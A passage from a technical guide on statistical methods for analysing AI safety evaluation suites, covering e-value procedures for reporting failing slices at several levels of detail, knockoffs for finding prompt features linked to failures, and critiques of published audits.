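A common choice for the weight is one divided by the number of basic units in the slice. In the suite, a subcategory then has a weight of 1, a category of five subcategories has 0.2, and a domain of 100 subcategories has 0.01. The weight can also reflect how dangerous a failure would be. Standard optimisation software can solve the problem.

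For nested slices with weights that fall as slices get larger, a simpler procedure called Focused e-BH gives the same report. For each possible cutoff t, the evaluator takes all slices with an e-value of at least t, keeps only the most specific ones, and counts them. They use the smallest cutoff among the observed e-values for which

t · (number of slices left) ≥ m/α.

It resembles Focused BH from the previous section, but it works with any trimming rule and any dependence.

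### What the evaluator has to fix in advance

The slice family must include slices at every level of detail the evaluator might report, even if the final report uses only one. The evaluator also fixes each slice's tolerated rate and bet size in advance. A slice invented while reading transcripts cannot be added later, because e-BH needs the number of slices beforehand, as Madras and colleagues point out.

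Gablenz and Sabatti also fix the weights wᵢ before seeing the results. Changing them afterwards would not break the FDR guarantee, because the guarantee covers every self-consistent report at once. But fixing them lets a reader rerun the program and check that it produces the published list.

If weights multiply the e-values themselves, however, the evaluator must fix them before seeing the data. Gablenz and Sabatti prove that the guarantee holds if the expected e-values of all acceptable slices add up to at most m. The evaluator may therefore multiply some e-values by more than 1 and others by less, as long as these weights add up to at most m. If α = 10% and each level gets an equal share of the total weight, a domain would need an e-value of 300 to be reported by itself, a category 6,000 and a subcategory 30,000. Without these weights, every slice would need 12,100.

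After seeing the results, the evaluator may choose a different level of detail for each failure, drop findings, or replace a subcategory with its category. The final report only has to remain self-consistent.

### Three levels in the running suite

With all three levels in the family, m grows from 200 to 1,210. At α = 10%, the e-value a slice needs on its own rises from 2,000 to 12,100. The table shows how many failures that takes, assuming independent prompts. For comparison, the last column uses exact p-values with the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.1/1,210, or about 0.00008.

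| Slice | Failures needed with λ = 3.16 | Failures needed with a bet suited to the level | Failures needed with the p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcategory (10 prompts) | 8 | 6 (bet on 50%) | 5 |
| Category (50 prompts) | 12 | 12 (bet on 20%) | 11 |
| Domain (1,000 prompts) | 117 | 83 (bet on 8%) | 79 |

When the family contained only categories, a category needed 11 failures. Adding 1,010 slices raises that requirement by only one failure, because replacing a pass with a failure multiplies the e-value by 4.75.

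The fixed bet is a poor choice for domains because its e-value exceeds 1 only if the observed failure rate is above 11%. A domain with 100 failures in 1,000 would have an e-value close to zero despite failing twice as often as tolerated. An evaluator who plans to search several levels should choose a separate bet for each. Even then, the Bonferroni correction needs fewer failures for subcategories, categories and domains. E-values become more useful in longer reports, because the e-value required of each slice falls as more slices are reported.

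To see how the program works, suppose four slices have large e-values with λ = 3.16, and no other slice has one above 100.

| Slice | Failures | E-value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud (domain) | 130 of 1,000 | 22 trillion | 0.01 |
| Forged prescriptions (category) | 13 of 50 | 116,000 | 0.2 |
| Forged opioid prescriptions (subcategory) | 7 of 10 | 9,780 | 1 |
| Gun smuggling (category) | 12 of 50 | 24,500 | 0.2 |

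The fraud domain has six or seven failures in each category, so no category stands out. The opioid subcategory is part of the forged prescriptions category, so the evaluator can report only one of the two. Each slice in a report of three needs an e-value of at least 4,033. The program selects the fraud domain, the gun smuggling category and the opioid subcategory, with a total weight of 1.21. Reporting all forged prescriptions instead of the opioid subcategory would give only 0.41.

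On its own, the opioid subcategory would fall short of 12,100, but the other two findings lower the requirement enough to include it. Gablenz and Sabatti saw a similar effect in a study of blood platelets, where their method reported 116 individual genetic variants and a separate analysis of individual variants reported none. Because the opioid finding depends on the others, an evaluator who later drops fraud and gun smuggling as already known must go back to reporting forged prescriptions as a whole.

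The evaluator can also trade detail for a stricter error level. The report with the opioid subcategory is self-consistent down to an α of about 4.1%, and the report with the whole category down to about 1.6%. *Tuning the false discovery rate in the closed eBH procedure* (Vovk, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the lowest possible α for each report length under closed e-BH. A longer report can have a lower α. For example, with e-values of 1, 10 and 10, reporting one slice requires an α of about 18%, but reporting two requires only about 14%.

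The evaluator may inspect all these options before choosing, and the guarantee is the same as for any α chosen after seeing the results. Vovk's algorithm always picks the slices with the largest e-values, even if they overlap. To avoid overlaps, the evaluator can instead run the linear program at several values of α.

### Two meanings of a failing domain

So far, a domain's null hypothesis has been that its average failure rate is at most 5%. Another possible null hypothesis is that every category in the domain has a failure rate of at most 5%. If r₁, …, r₂₀ are the failure rates of the 20 categories in a domain, the two hypotheses are

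average: (r₁ + … + r₂₀)/20 ≤ 0.05,

strict: rⱼ ≤ 0.05 for every category j.

If the strict hypothesis is true, so is the average one. Rejecting the average hypothesis therefore shows that the domain fails too often overall and that at least one of its categories does too. Rejecting the strict hypothesis shows only that some category fails too often, not which one, and the domain as a whole may still be well within the tolerated rate.

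Suppose a model fails on 40% of requests in one of the 20 categories of drug requests and on 1% in each of the others. The average is 2.95%, so the average hypothesis is true and the strict one is false. If the test produces 20 failures in the bad category and ten elsewhere, the bad category has an e-value of about 6 billion, while the bet on all 1,000 prompts together ends with practically nothing. A correct summary would be "the model fails too often on at least one kind of drug request." Leaving out "at least one kind of" would make it misleading.

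*The E-measure* (2026) proposes as an axiom that if one hypothesis implies another, the evidence against the first should be at least as strong as the evidence against the second. The strict hypothesis implies the average one, so the evidence against it should be at least as strong. An evaluator can ensure this by using the same e-value for both, since any e-value that is valid for the average hypothesis is also valid for the strict one. An e-value that is valid for the strict hypothesis may not be valid for the average one, as the example shows.

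Betting on the pooled prompts with a single λ tests the average hypothesis. This test remains valid when failure rates differ between categories, for the same reason as with a fixed list of unequal prompts. If the evaluator uses a different λ for each category, the product of the category e-values tests only the strict hypothesis. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. The suite has 50 prompts per category, but real users may send far more requests of one kind than another.

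The pooled bet also needs more independence than the category bets. For example, the categories on forged prescriptions and drug smuggling might share ten templates. Each category's e-value can still be valid, but because the domain contains both categories, its e-value is valid only if the evaluator bets on each template's mean across the whole domain.

Averaging the category e-values avoids this problem but tests only the strict hypothesis, and Gablenz and Sabatti note that their program would then never report a group such as a domain. If a domain's average e-value is high enough for the report, at least one of its categories also has a high enough e-value, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Replacing the domain with that category keeps the report the same length and increases its weight.

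In the fraud domain, the categories with six failures have e-values of about 2, and those with seven have e-values of about 10. These e-values average about 6, compared with 22 trillion for the pooled bet. To detect a weakness spread thinly over a whole domain, the evaluator has to pool the responses rather than average the categories' e-values.

### Using the links between nested slices

The linear program does not use the fact that a domain consists of its categories. If every category is within the tolerated rate, the domain is too, under either definition. Some combinations of acceptable and failing slices are therefore impossible, and a method that does not rule them out is stricter than necessary.

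Closed e-BH checks a report against every set of slices that might be the acceptable ones, and Xu and colleagues show that the evaluator may skip sets that cannot occur. Suppose a domain D has only two categories, A and B, and the e-values are 12 for D, 18 for A and 0 for B, with α = 10%. The evaluator can report A alone only if the average e-value is at least 10 in every possible set that contains A.

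| Slices assumed acceptable | Average e-value | Can this be the full set of acceptable slices? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | Yes |
| A and B | 9 | No, because D would be acceptable too |
| A and D | 15 | Only under the average definition |
| A, B and D | 10 | Yes |

Only the second row falls below 10, and it describes an impossible situation, so the evaluator may report A by itself. Without the link between the slices, closed e-BH would let the evaluator report A and D together but not A alone, and ordinary e-BH would not let the evaluator report anything.

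The gain can be larger when there are more links. Xu and colleagues consider the six pairwise comparisons between four quantities. If the first quantity equals the second and the second equals the third, the first must equal the third. Rules like this exclude 49 of the 63 non-empty sets of equalities. In one of their examples, using the links allows three differences to be reported instead of one. The fast check for a report in closed e-BH ignores such links, so a suite with 1,210 slices would need a custom search to use them.

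Under the strict definition, a failure in any category also makes the domain's null hypothesis false. The Structured Holm method, which controls the FWER, therefore adds the domain to the report whenever it reports one of the categories, and this doesn't raise the FWER. Doing the same under the average definition would be a mistake, because seven failures in ten opioid prompts are little evidence about the average over the other 990 prompts in the drugs domain.

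### Alternatives based on p-values

Several p-value methods also handle slices at different levels of detail. They differ in what dependence between p-values they allow and in which part of the report their guarantee covers.

Focused BH, like the linear program, controls the FDR among the most specific findings. For nested slices, Katsevich and colleagues prove this under positive dependence. A suite with independent prompts meets that condition, because extra failures in a subcategory also increase the counts for its category and domain. Slices that cross each other can violate the monotonicity condition that the method needs under positive dependence. For example, if French prompts and fraud prompts are already on the list, adding French fraud prompts replaces both, so the list shrinks from two findings to one. The standard method would then need independent p-values, which overlapping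 slices do not have. A more conservative version works under any dependence, as do the e-value program and Focused e-BH.

Many evaluators work from the top down, examining the categories in a domain only if the domain as a whole looks bad. *Detecting Where Effects Occur by Testing Hypotheses in Order* (2026) proves that stopping at the first non-significant result limits false alarms when every null hypothesis is true. But a failing domain can contain many acceptable categories. If only one of its 20 categories fails and the evaluator runs independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm among the other 19 is up to 62%.

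Daniel Yekutieli's top-down method corrects for this and controls the FDR among the most specific findings, but its proof requires independent p-values throughout the tree. It also uses a much stricter level at each step. For a tree with three levels and a target FDR of 10%, the version Katsevich and colleagues tested would run the Benjamini–Hochberg rule at about 1.7%. The proof in *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (2017), which covers other error rates for trees, also relies on independence between groups of hypotheses.

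*DAGGER* (Ramdas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents a top-down method that reports a slice only if it also reports every larger slice directly above it. The method controls the false discovery rate (FDR) when the tests are independent or positively dependent, and under any dependence if the evaluator uses stricter cutoffs. The guarantee covers the whole list, including the larger slices, so it may not hold if the evaluator keeps only the most specific findings.

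Top-down testing can also miss concentrated failures. If the evaluator first tests a domain's average, seven failures on opioid prompts will hardly affect the result, and they may never look further. Testing the strict hypothesis helps. A standard way to do this is the Simes test, which combines the p-values of the n subslices into

min over k of p(k) · n/k,

where p(k) is the k-th smallest p-value. One very small p-value is enough to make the result small. The test is valid for independent or positively dependent p-values.

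The p-filter uses the Simes test to control the FDR at every level at once. *The p-filter* (Barber and Ramdas, 2015) shows why testing each level separately is not enough. In its example of 20 hypotheses in four groups, one group is significant although none of its members is, and another has a significant member although the group is not. Discarding the conflicting findings would remove the inconsistency but lose the FDR guarantee. The p-filter instead chooses the cutoffs for all levels together and reports a hypothesis only if it and all the groups that contain it pass. The groupings need not be nested, so the same hypotheses can be grouped by both language and topic. The method requires positive dependence, but Gablenz and Sabatti describe an e-value version that does not.

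Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) at each level is a good choice if readers will see separate tables for domains, categories and subcategories, because each table then has its own FDR guarantee. These guarantees do not cover a single list of the most specific findings drawn from all three tables.

| Method | Dependence allowed | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| E-value program, Focused e-BH | Any | FDR of the most specific findings |
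| Focused BH | Positive, for nested slices | FDR of the most specific findings |
| Yekutieli's method | Independence | FDR of the most specific findings |
| DAGGER | Any, with stricter cutoffs | FDR of the full list, including larger slices |
| p-filter | Positive | FDR at each level separately |
| Structured Holm | Any, under the strict definition | FWER, even after trimming |

How much each method finds depends on where the failures are. In simulations by Katsevich and colleagues, Yekutieli's method did better than Focused BH when the real effects were concentrated in one part of the tree and worse when they were scattered. They also tested 3,265 disease codes for links to one genetic variant, with a target of 5%. Focused BH reported 24 of the most specific links, Structured Holm 13 and Yekutieli's method only one, because the links were scattered across many types of disease. A safety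 evaluator who doesn't know whether a model's weaknesses are concentrated in one domain would take a considerable risk by using a method that works only from the top down.

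## Using knockoffs to find prompt features linked to failure

The e-value methods in the previous sections test whether a model fails too often in a slice. A developer who wants to fix the failures also needs to know what the failing prompts have in common, and the slice's name may be a poor guide. Suppose 10% of a suite's prompts are about drugs. Half of the drug prompts use role-play, for example by asking the model to speak as a chemist in a novel, but only 5% of the other prompts do. The model fails on 30% of role-play prompts and 2% of the rest, whatever the topic. Its failure rate on drug prompts is then

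0.5 · 30% + 0.5 · 2% = 16%,

compared with 3.4% on all other topics. An evaluator who reports drugs as a failing slice is right, because 16% is well above the tolerated 5%. But once the evaluator knows whether a prompt uses role-play, the topic is no further help in predicting failure.

Knockoffs let an evaluator search for the features that do help, over and above all the other features on record. As before, Y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Let Xⱼ be feature j of the prompt, and let X₋ⱼ stand for all the other features. The null hypothesis for feature j is

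Y ⫫ Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ,

which means that among prompts with the same values of the other features, feature j is unrelated to failure. Statisticians call a feature null if this hypothesis is true. In the example, the drug label is null and the role-play label is not.

This hypothesis does not depend on the tolerated rate. If role-play raised the failure rate from 0.01% to 0.1%, the role-play label would not be null, even though every slice would be acceptable. Whether a label is null also depends on what the evaluator records. If the data had no role-play label, the drug label would no longer be null.

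### One phrase behind 146 findings

An audit of GPT-2 small, an early language model, shows how one prompt feature can produce a long list of findings. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave the model 300 sentences in which one of two named people hands something to the other, and asked it to supply the recipient's name. It failed on 61 of them. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many features that people can often interpret. Of its 24,576 features, 146 differed significantly between failures and successes after a correction that controls the FWER.

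The strongest feature, published with the label "cryptographic keys", was 56 times as active on sentences GPT-2 failed as on those it passed. It was active almost only when the object changing hands was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with that phrase and on 19 of the other 255. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed those 45 sentences and repeated the analysis, only five features remained significant.

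They used t-tests, not knockoffs. Part of the drop is lost sensitivity, since 19 failures provide much less evidence than 61. But the largest difference between failed and successful sentences also shrank, from 2.9 standard deviations to 1.4, and a smaller sample doesn't by itself make differences smaller, so most of the 146 features had probably been tracking the phrase.

Two further checks support this. Switching off the "cryptographic keys" feature did not improve the model's accuracy on the 45 sentences, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated four new sets of sentences, the model still failed on at least 75% of those with "the keys", but a different internal feature topped the list every time, so the reliable finding was about the prompt's wording.

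### Building the copies

Removing prompts by hand works if the evaluator already suspects the phrase. Knockoffs adjust for all the recorded features at once. Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced them in 2015, and Candès and colleagues extended them in 2018 to outcomes of any kind. The extended method doesn't require a model of how features affect failure, but the evaluator has to know how the features are distributed across prompts.

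For every feature, the evaluator generates a synthetic copy X̃ⱼ, its knockoff. Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, state the swap condition that the copies must meet:

(Xⱼ, X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ, X̃₋ⱼ) has the same distribution as (X̃ⱼ, Xⱼ, X₋ⱼ, X̃₋ⱼ).

The knockoff method assumes exchangeability, meaning that if someone swapped a feature with its copy and left everything else in place, nobody could tell from the features alone. The evaluator must also generate the copies without using the responses, so that a copy can't carry any information about failure that the real features lack.

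One way to satisfy the swap condition is to go through the features in order and draw each copy from the distribution of the real feature, given all the other features and the copies already made. In the example, 53% of role-play prompts and 5.5% of the others are about drugs, so the copy of the drug label marks prompts at random at the same rates within each group. The evaluator then draws the copy of the role-play label in the same way, given the drug label and its copy. Shuffling a column of labels at random does not satisfy the condition, because it destroys the column's relation to the other columns.

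| Label | Failure rate of prompts with the real label | With its knockoff | With a shuffled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 16% | 16% | 4.7% |
| Role-play | 30% | 14% | 4.7% |

Role-play appears in half of the prompts marked by the drug knockoff and half of the real drug prompts, so both groups fail equally often. The drug label would look important if it were compared with a shuffled label instead. The role-play label is clearly more strongly linked to failure than its knockoff, because it contains information about failure that the drug label does not.

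### From copies to a report

The evaluator next fits one model that predicts failure from all the features and all the copies, and measures how much each contributes. A common choice is the lasso, a regression that sets the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero. If βⱼ is the coefficient of feature j and β̃ⱼ that of its copy, the statistic is

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|.

A large positive W is evidence that the feature matters. Other measures of importance, such as those from a random forest, also work, as long as swapping a feature with its copy flips the sign of W. Because the formula uses absolute values, a feature that makes failures rarer can also have a large W, so the evaluator has to check the direction of each effect before reporting it.

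For a null feature, the real label and its copy are interchangeable even when the responses are taken into account. Its W is therefore as likely to be negative as positive. More precisely, given the sizes |W₁|, |W₂| and so on, the signs of the null features are independent fair coin flips. The number of features with W ≤ −t is then a reasonable estimate of how many null features have W ≥ t by luck. The evaluator uses the smallest cutoff T at which

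(1 + number of features with W ≤ −T) / (number of features with W ≥ T) ≤ α

and reports every feature with W ≥ T. If no cutoff qualifies, the report is empty.

Take 14 wording features, such as role-play, flattery and claims of a medical purpose, with these values of W:

9.1, 7.4, 6.0, 5.2, 4.8, −3.9, 3.1, 2.7, 2.2, 1.9, 1.5, −1.1, 0.8, −0.6.

| Cutoff | Features at or above it | Features at or below its negative | Estimated share of false alarms |
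|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 20% |
| 3.1 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 33% |
| 1.5 | 10 | 1 | 2/10 = 20% |
| 0.8 | 11 | 2 | 3/11 = 27% |

At α = 20%, the smallest qualifying cutoff is 1.5 and the evaluator reports ten features. The share rises and falls as the cutoff changes, so stopping at the first cutoff that fails could miss the smallest one that qualifies.

The 1 in the numerator is essential. Suppose n null features have a |W| of at least t, and V of them are positive. Then

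𝔼[V / (1 + n − V)] = 1 − 2⁻ⁿ,

which is always below 1. Without the 1, the ratio would be infinite whenever all n coins came up positive. This calculation is for a fixed t, but Barber and Candès proved that the bound of 1 also holds at the cutoff T that the rule selects, which is why the FDR is at most α.

### Knockoffs as e-values

Ren and Barber show that the knockoff report is identical to an e-BH report. If there are p features, they give each feature with W ≥ T the value

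e = p / (1 + number of features with W ≤ −T)

and every other feature zero. In the example, the ten reported features get 14/2 = 7. For a report of ten, e-BH requires at least 14/(0.2 · 10), which is also 7.

These are not quite e-values, since the value for a single null feature could have an expectation above 1. But the bound above implies that the expectations for all null features add up to at most p, which is enough for e-BH, as with the weighted e-values in the previous section.

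Knockoff copies are random, so two evaluators with the same data can publish different lists. The e-value form helps with this. Ren and Barber draw many sets of copies, compute the e-values for each set, average them and apply e-BH to the averages. The averages meet the same condition as the e-values from each set, so the FDR guarantee still holds. In their experiments, this made the reports far more stable and detected about as many real features.

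Averaging can exclude a feature that is selected in most draws. A feature selected in nine of ten draws, with an e-value of 7 each time, averages 6.3 and falls short of the required 7. Ren and Barber therefore compute T in each draw at a stricter level than the final α, for example half of it, so that the e-values of selected features exceed the requirement by some margin.

### Choosing between single features and groups

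Knockoffs may miss a feature linked to failure when another feature nearly duplicates it. If almost every prompt tagged "fictional setting" is also tagged "role-play", neither tag adds much information about failure once the other is known. The evaluator may then be unable to report either tag, even if the model fails on most of these prompts. They could instead test the two tags as a group. The null hypothesis is that neither tag is related to failure once all the features outside the group are known. Rejecting it supports the claim that some kind of fictional framing is linked to failure.

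The previous section described how Gablenz and Sabatti use a linear program to choose a level of detail for each finding. Their version for knockoffs, KeLP (knockoff e-value linear program), makes this choice between single features and groups. The evaluator builds a separate set of copies for each level. At a level with groups, the swap condition applies to whole groups: exchanging all members of a group with their copies must leave the joint distribution unchanged. Each group A at level ℓ then gets the e-value

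e_A = c_ℓ / (1 + number of groups at that level with W ≤ −T_ℓ) if W_A ≥ T_ℓ,

and zero otherwise. The linear program takes these e-values as input.

The evaluator has to fix a multiplier c_ℓ and an FDR level γ_ℓ for each level ℓ of hypotheses. The multipliers can sum to at most the total number of hypotheses across all levels, and Gablenz and Sabatti divide this total equally. The usual knockoff rule, run at γ_ℓ, gives the cutoff T_ℓ. A larger γ_ℓ can produce more non-zero e-values, but they tend to be smaller. For problems of moderate size, Gablenz and Sabatti recommend setting γ_ℓ to α/2 or α/4. The FDR guarantee holds for any values fixed in advance, so these choices affect only how much the method finds.

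Gablenz and Sabatti tested KeLP on simulated data with 1,000 features in blocks of five. Within a block, neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.8, and a random subset of the features affected the outcome. KeLP could report single features or whole blocks. Averaged over 100 runs per setting, the FDR stayed within the target. KeLP reported mostly blocks when there was little evidence and moved to single features as the evidence grew. It found nearly as many real effects as the shortcut of running knockoffs at each level separately and keeping the most specific findings, which has no FDR guarantee. They also tried to repair the shortcut by applying e-BH to the findings it kept, at a suitably reduced α, but the repaired version found practically nothing.

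The guarantee reduced the number of findings more on real data. In an analysis of genetic variants linked to height, KeLP made 2,463 findings and the shortcut made 4,413. Both reported 53 single variants. The largest gap was among groups spanning about 20,000 letters of DNA, where KeLP reported 245 and the shortcut reported 932.

KeLP is hard to use on a safety suite because a suite is much smaller than a genome. Suppose an evaluator tags every prompt with 60 wording features in 12 groups of five. That gives 72 hypotheses, so with equal multipliers no e-value can exceed 36. At α = 10%, every finding in a report R needs an e-value of at least 720/|R|, so the report must contain at least 20 non-overlapping findings. At the group level, the recommended γ of 5% would require at least 20 groups with a large W, and there are only 12. A larger γ would make group findings possible, but the report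 would still need at least 20 findings in total.

### Reports that are too short

Reports from ordinary knockoffs also have a minimum length. Even if no feature has a large negative W, the estimated share of false alarms is 1 divided by the number of reported features, so a non-empty report needs at least 1/α features. At α = 10%, that is ten. If a model has only two or three real weaknesses, the report will usually be empty, however strong the evidence for each. The betting e-values have no such minimum, so a report can contain a single category.

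Fischer and Sechidis (2025), in *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values*, propose choosing the level α from the data. The evaluator sets an initial level and runs the knockoff rule. If the rule selects any features, the evaluator reports them and states the estimated share of false alarms as the new level, which is never above the initial one. If it selects none, the evaluator reports every feature whose W is larger than the absolute value of the most negative W, and states a level of 1 divided by the number of features reported.

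At an initial level of 10%, the ordinary rule selects none of the 14 features in the example. The most negative W is −3.9, so the evaluator may instead report the five features with W of 4.8 or more, at a level of 20%. The guarantee is the same as for e-BH with α chosen after seeing the results.

Fischer and Sechidis simulated data with 50 features, three of them relevant, and set the initial level at 20%. The table shows the results of 2,000 runs.

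| Ordinary knockoffs at 20% | Runs | Features reported with α chosen afterwards | Average stated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features reported | 1,490 | 3.27 on average | 31.3% |
| At least five features reported | 510 | The same features | 17.8% |

When α was chosen afterwards, the method most often selected three features (924 runs) or four (499 runs), close to the true number. The average FDP stayed below 20% for both methods.

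The ordinary method did worse in this simulation than its FDR suggests. Only three features were relevant, so every report of five or more features contained at least two false alarms, an FDP of at least 40%. The average FDP stayed below 20% because three quarters of the reports were empty. When a model has few weaknesses, a reader should expect much of a non-empty knockoff report at α = 20% to be wrong.

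Choosing α afterwards avoids padding the list, but a short list still has a high stated level, which is at least 33% for three features, at least 50% for two, and 100% for one. An evaluator who has promised never to go above 10% still can't publish any of these lists. If the evaluator suspects two or three particular features, it is better to write new prompts and test those slices directly.

### Which parts of a knockoff list may stand alone

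Evaluators who want to shorten a knockoff report have a little more freedom than with the Benjamini–Hochberg rule. Xu and colleagues apply their e-Closure Principle to knockoffs and find that the evaluator may publish any part of the list that contains at least

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −T) / α

features. In the example, one feature is below −1.5, so at α = 20% the minimum is 2/0.2 = 10 and the evaluator has to publish the whole list. At α = 25% the list has the same ten features but the minimum is eight, so they may drop any two. The dropped features need not be the weakest ones. They could be the two that the developer already knows about. The principle never allows a longer list than the original.

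Fischer and Sechidis turn the rule around. The evaluator chooses the features to publish, for any reason, and then calculates the level that they can state. For a single set of copies it is

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −T) / (number of features published),

provided that all of them were on the original list. An evaluator who ran the example at 20% and wants to publish only four new features would have to state a level of 2/4, or 50%. With averaged e-values, the level depends on the smallest average among the published features, so one weak entry can spoil the figure for all the others.

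### Where evaluation suites violate the assumptions

The swap condition requires the evaluator to know the joint distribution of the features. Geneticists have good models of how people inherit DNA, and in many fields researchers can estimate the distribution from plentiful data without outcomes. An evaluator could use a large collection of ungraded prompts, but only if they came from the same source as the suite. For most suites, a few people wrote prompts to fill categories, and no distribution describes how they combined topic, tone and language. Wen, Ren and Zou (2026) write in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* that FDR control with knockoffs depends heavily on how accurately the analyst estimates the features' joint distribution. If the copies fail to reproduce a correlation between two features, a null feature can score higher than its copy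 more than half the time, and the count of negative W values then underestimates the number of false alarms.

Wen and colleagues offer an alternative that does not require knowing the features' distribution. The analyst fits a model to part of the data. For each feature, they make a new split of the remaining data into two halves, then measure the model's error on one half unchanged and on the other with a constant in place of that feature. For a null feature, the difference between the two errors is about as likely to be negative as positive, so the analyst can use a cutoff rule like the one for knockoffs. The method controls the FDR only in the limit of large samples, and it assumes that the prompts are independent.

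An evaluator who generates new prompts can avoid the problem by assigning features at random. For example, a program could flip a separate coin for each feature to decide whether a prompt uses role-play, is in French or claims a medical purpose. The evaluator then knows the exact distribution of the features and can make valid knockoff copies by flipping the coins again. The prompts in the GPT-2 audit came from a generator that combined names, objects and places from fixed lists, so a knockoff analysis of those choices would have been straightforward.

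Topic labels are harder to test because they determine each other. A prompt in the subcategory "forged opioid prescriptions" is always in the category "forged prescriptions" and the drugs domain. Once the evaluator knows the subcategory, the category label adds no information, so its null hypothesis is true however often the model fails in that category. Labels at the same level also determine each other. If every prompt belongs to exactly one of 200 categories, any 199 of the category labels determine the last one. The only valid copy of such a label is the label itself, which gives W = 0, so knockoffs cannot test the running suite's 1,210 slices. The evaluator can instead treat topic as one feature with many possible values and use knockoffs for features that vary freely within a topic, such as wording, language or length.

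Knockoffs assume that the rows of the data, here the prompts, are independent draws, but prompts from the same template are not. Suppose there are ten templates with five paraphrases each, and the paraphrases of each template are all polite or all blunt. If the evaluator draws the copy of the politeness label separately for each prompt, the copy will vary within templates, while the real label does not. Prompts from one template tend to fail together, so the real label can match the pattern of failures by luck in a way that its copy cannot. Null features will then have positive W values too often. As with the e-values, the evaluator can fix this by treating each template as one row and using the share of its paraphrases that fail as the outcome. That leaves ten rows, far too few to fit a model with dozens of features.

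The features must also come from the prompts alone. If a language model tags conversations as "persistent user" after reading the whole transcript, including the response, it may use the tag more readily when the response was harmful. In that case, the tag predicts failure beyond the other features and knockoffs will correctly select it, but the finding is about the tagging model, not persistent users. The features that Broadwater and Broadwater use to predict failures on safety prompts largely avoid this problem because they derive from the text, the benchmark's metadata and the similarity between prompts. However, some of them describe a prompt's position in a network of similar prompts, which changes when the evaluator adds or removes other prompts, so the rows are not independent.

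### Published uses on language models

No published study appears to apply knockoffs to the slices of a safety suite. The closest use on a language model is in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025), which used knockoffs to look for internal features of a small model, Pythia-70M, that carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. Of 32,768 sparse-autoencoder features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activity, computed them for 4,096 sentences and generated one set of knockoff copies. At α = 10%, the procedure selected 129 features.

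The copies are the weak point of this analysis. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution, but sparse-autoencoder features are exactly zero most of the time. One of the ten strongest features was active on only 5% of the sentences. A Gaussian copy is practically never zero, so it is easy to tell from the original, and this violates the swap condition. The results don't show how much this affected the list. A second set of copies might also have produced a different list, which Ren and Barber's averaging method would have addressed.

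Enkhbayar also suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 features are false positives, but an FDR of 10% does not guarantee this for any single list. The paper concludes that the other 383 features are noise, which the analysis does not show. Some may be near-duplicates of each other, and others may have effects too small to detect. The paper also describes features with strongly negative W values as misleading, but null features have negative values half the time by design, and the method relies on those values to estimate the number of false alarms.

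The nearest published method that deals with failures rather than internal features is JANUS, from *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026). It compares error rates between prompts with and without a property, and uses shuffled labels, called decoys, to estimate how large a difference can arise by chance. Properties that pass this stage must also show a difference of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, on held-out prompts. The decoys are not knockoffs because they don't preserve the relations between properties. JANUS also tests each property's link to errors without adjusting for the other properties.

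Repantis and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions about documents with linked tables. The model made errors on 65% of questions that required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the rest. JANUS reported six properties, five of which involved long chains, alone or combined with something else. Repantis and colleagues sensibly treat these five as one pattern. Knockoffs are designed to separate overlapping properties, but they couldn't test a property like "long chain and indirect question" alongside its two parts, because the parts determine it. The evaluator would have to include only the parts and use a prediction model that can detect combinations.

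JANUS does not guarantee FDR control. Its FDP estimate omits the added 1 in the numerator, so the estimate is zero whenever no decoy reaches the cutoff. Repantis and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling the model's errors, which makes every finding false. On one benchmark with 41 properties and 100 decoys, the decoy stage selected at least one property in 23% of repetitions, compared with 4.6% for the Benjamini–Hochberg rule at the same nominal level of 10%. The check on held-back prompts reduced these figures to 8.5% and 1.4%. With 1,000 decoys, the decoy stage alone selected at least one property in about 10% of repetitions.

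The audits were also small. On that benchmark, which had 115 questions, the error rates inside and outside a slice would have to differ by 46 or 47 percentage points for JANUS to detect a single real pattern 80% of the time. It would detect a 15-point difference less than 4% of the time. JANUS reported no patterns on this benchmark, but with so few questions it could easily have missed a serious weakness.

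## Testing slices invented during the search

An evaluator reading a model's failed responses may notice that several were to users who claimed to be nurses. The suite has no slice for such requests, so the evaluator creates one and counts the failures in it. They can't run e-BH on this slice, because m would have to include every other pattern they might have noticed, and nobody can count those.

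An evaluator can correct for a very large family of slices as long as the family has a limit. If the evaluator agrees in advance to consider only slices defined by up to three of 20 yes-or-no attributes, m is 9,920, and reporting one slice alone at α = 10% requires an e-value of 99,200. With the bet used for the categories (λ = 3.16), that takes 13 failures in 50 prompts, only two more than for a family of 200. Free text has no useful limit, since ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10⁴⁰ descriptions. Correcting for all of them would require an e-value of 10⁴¹, and even 50 failures in 50 prompts would give only about 10³⁰.

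### Slices built from the failures themselves

If the true failure rate is 5% everywhere, the suite of 10,000 prompts produces about 500 failures. An evaluator who groups ten of them under one heading, and leaves out similar prompts that passed, has a slice with ten failures in ten. The bet then gives an e-value of 4¹⁰, or about a million. It isn't valid, because the evaluator picked the prompts after seeing the responses. The calculation is valid only if prompts in an acceptable slice fail at most 5% of the time, but these prompts were chosen because they failed, so their observed failure rate is 100%.

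*ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes an automated search for a model's weaknesses, defines a failure mode as a set of failed test cases that share a common cause. This is a reasonable way to organise failures for a developer, but a failure rate can't be calculated from a set that contains only failures.

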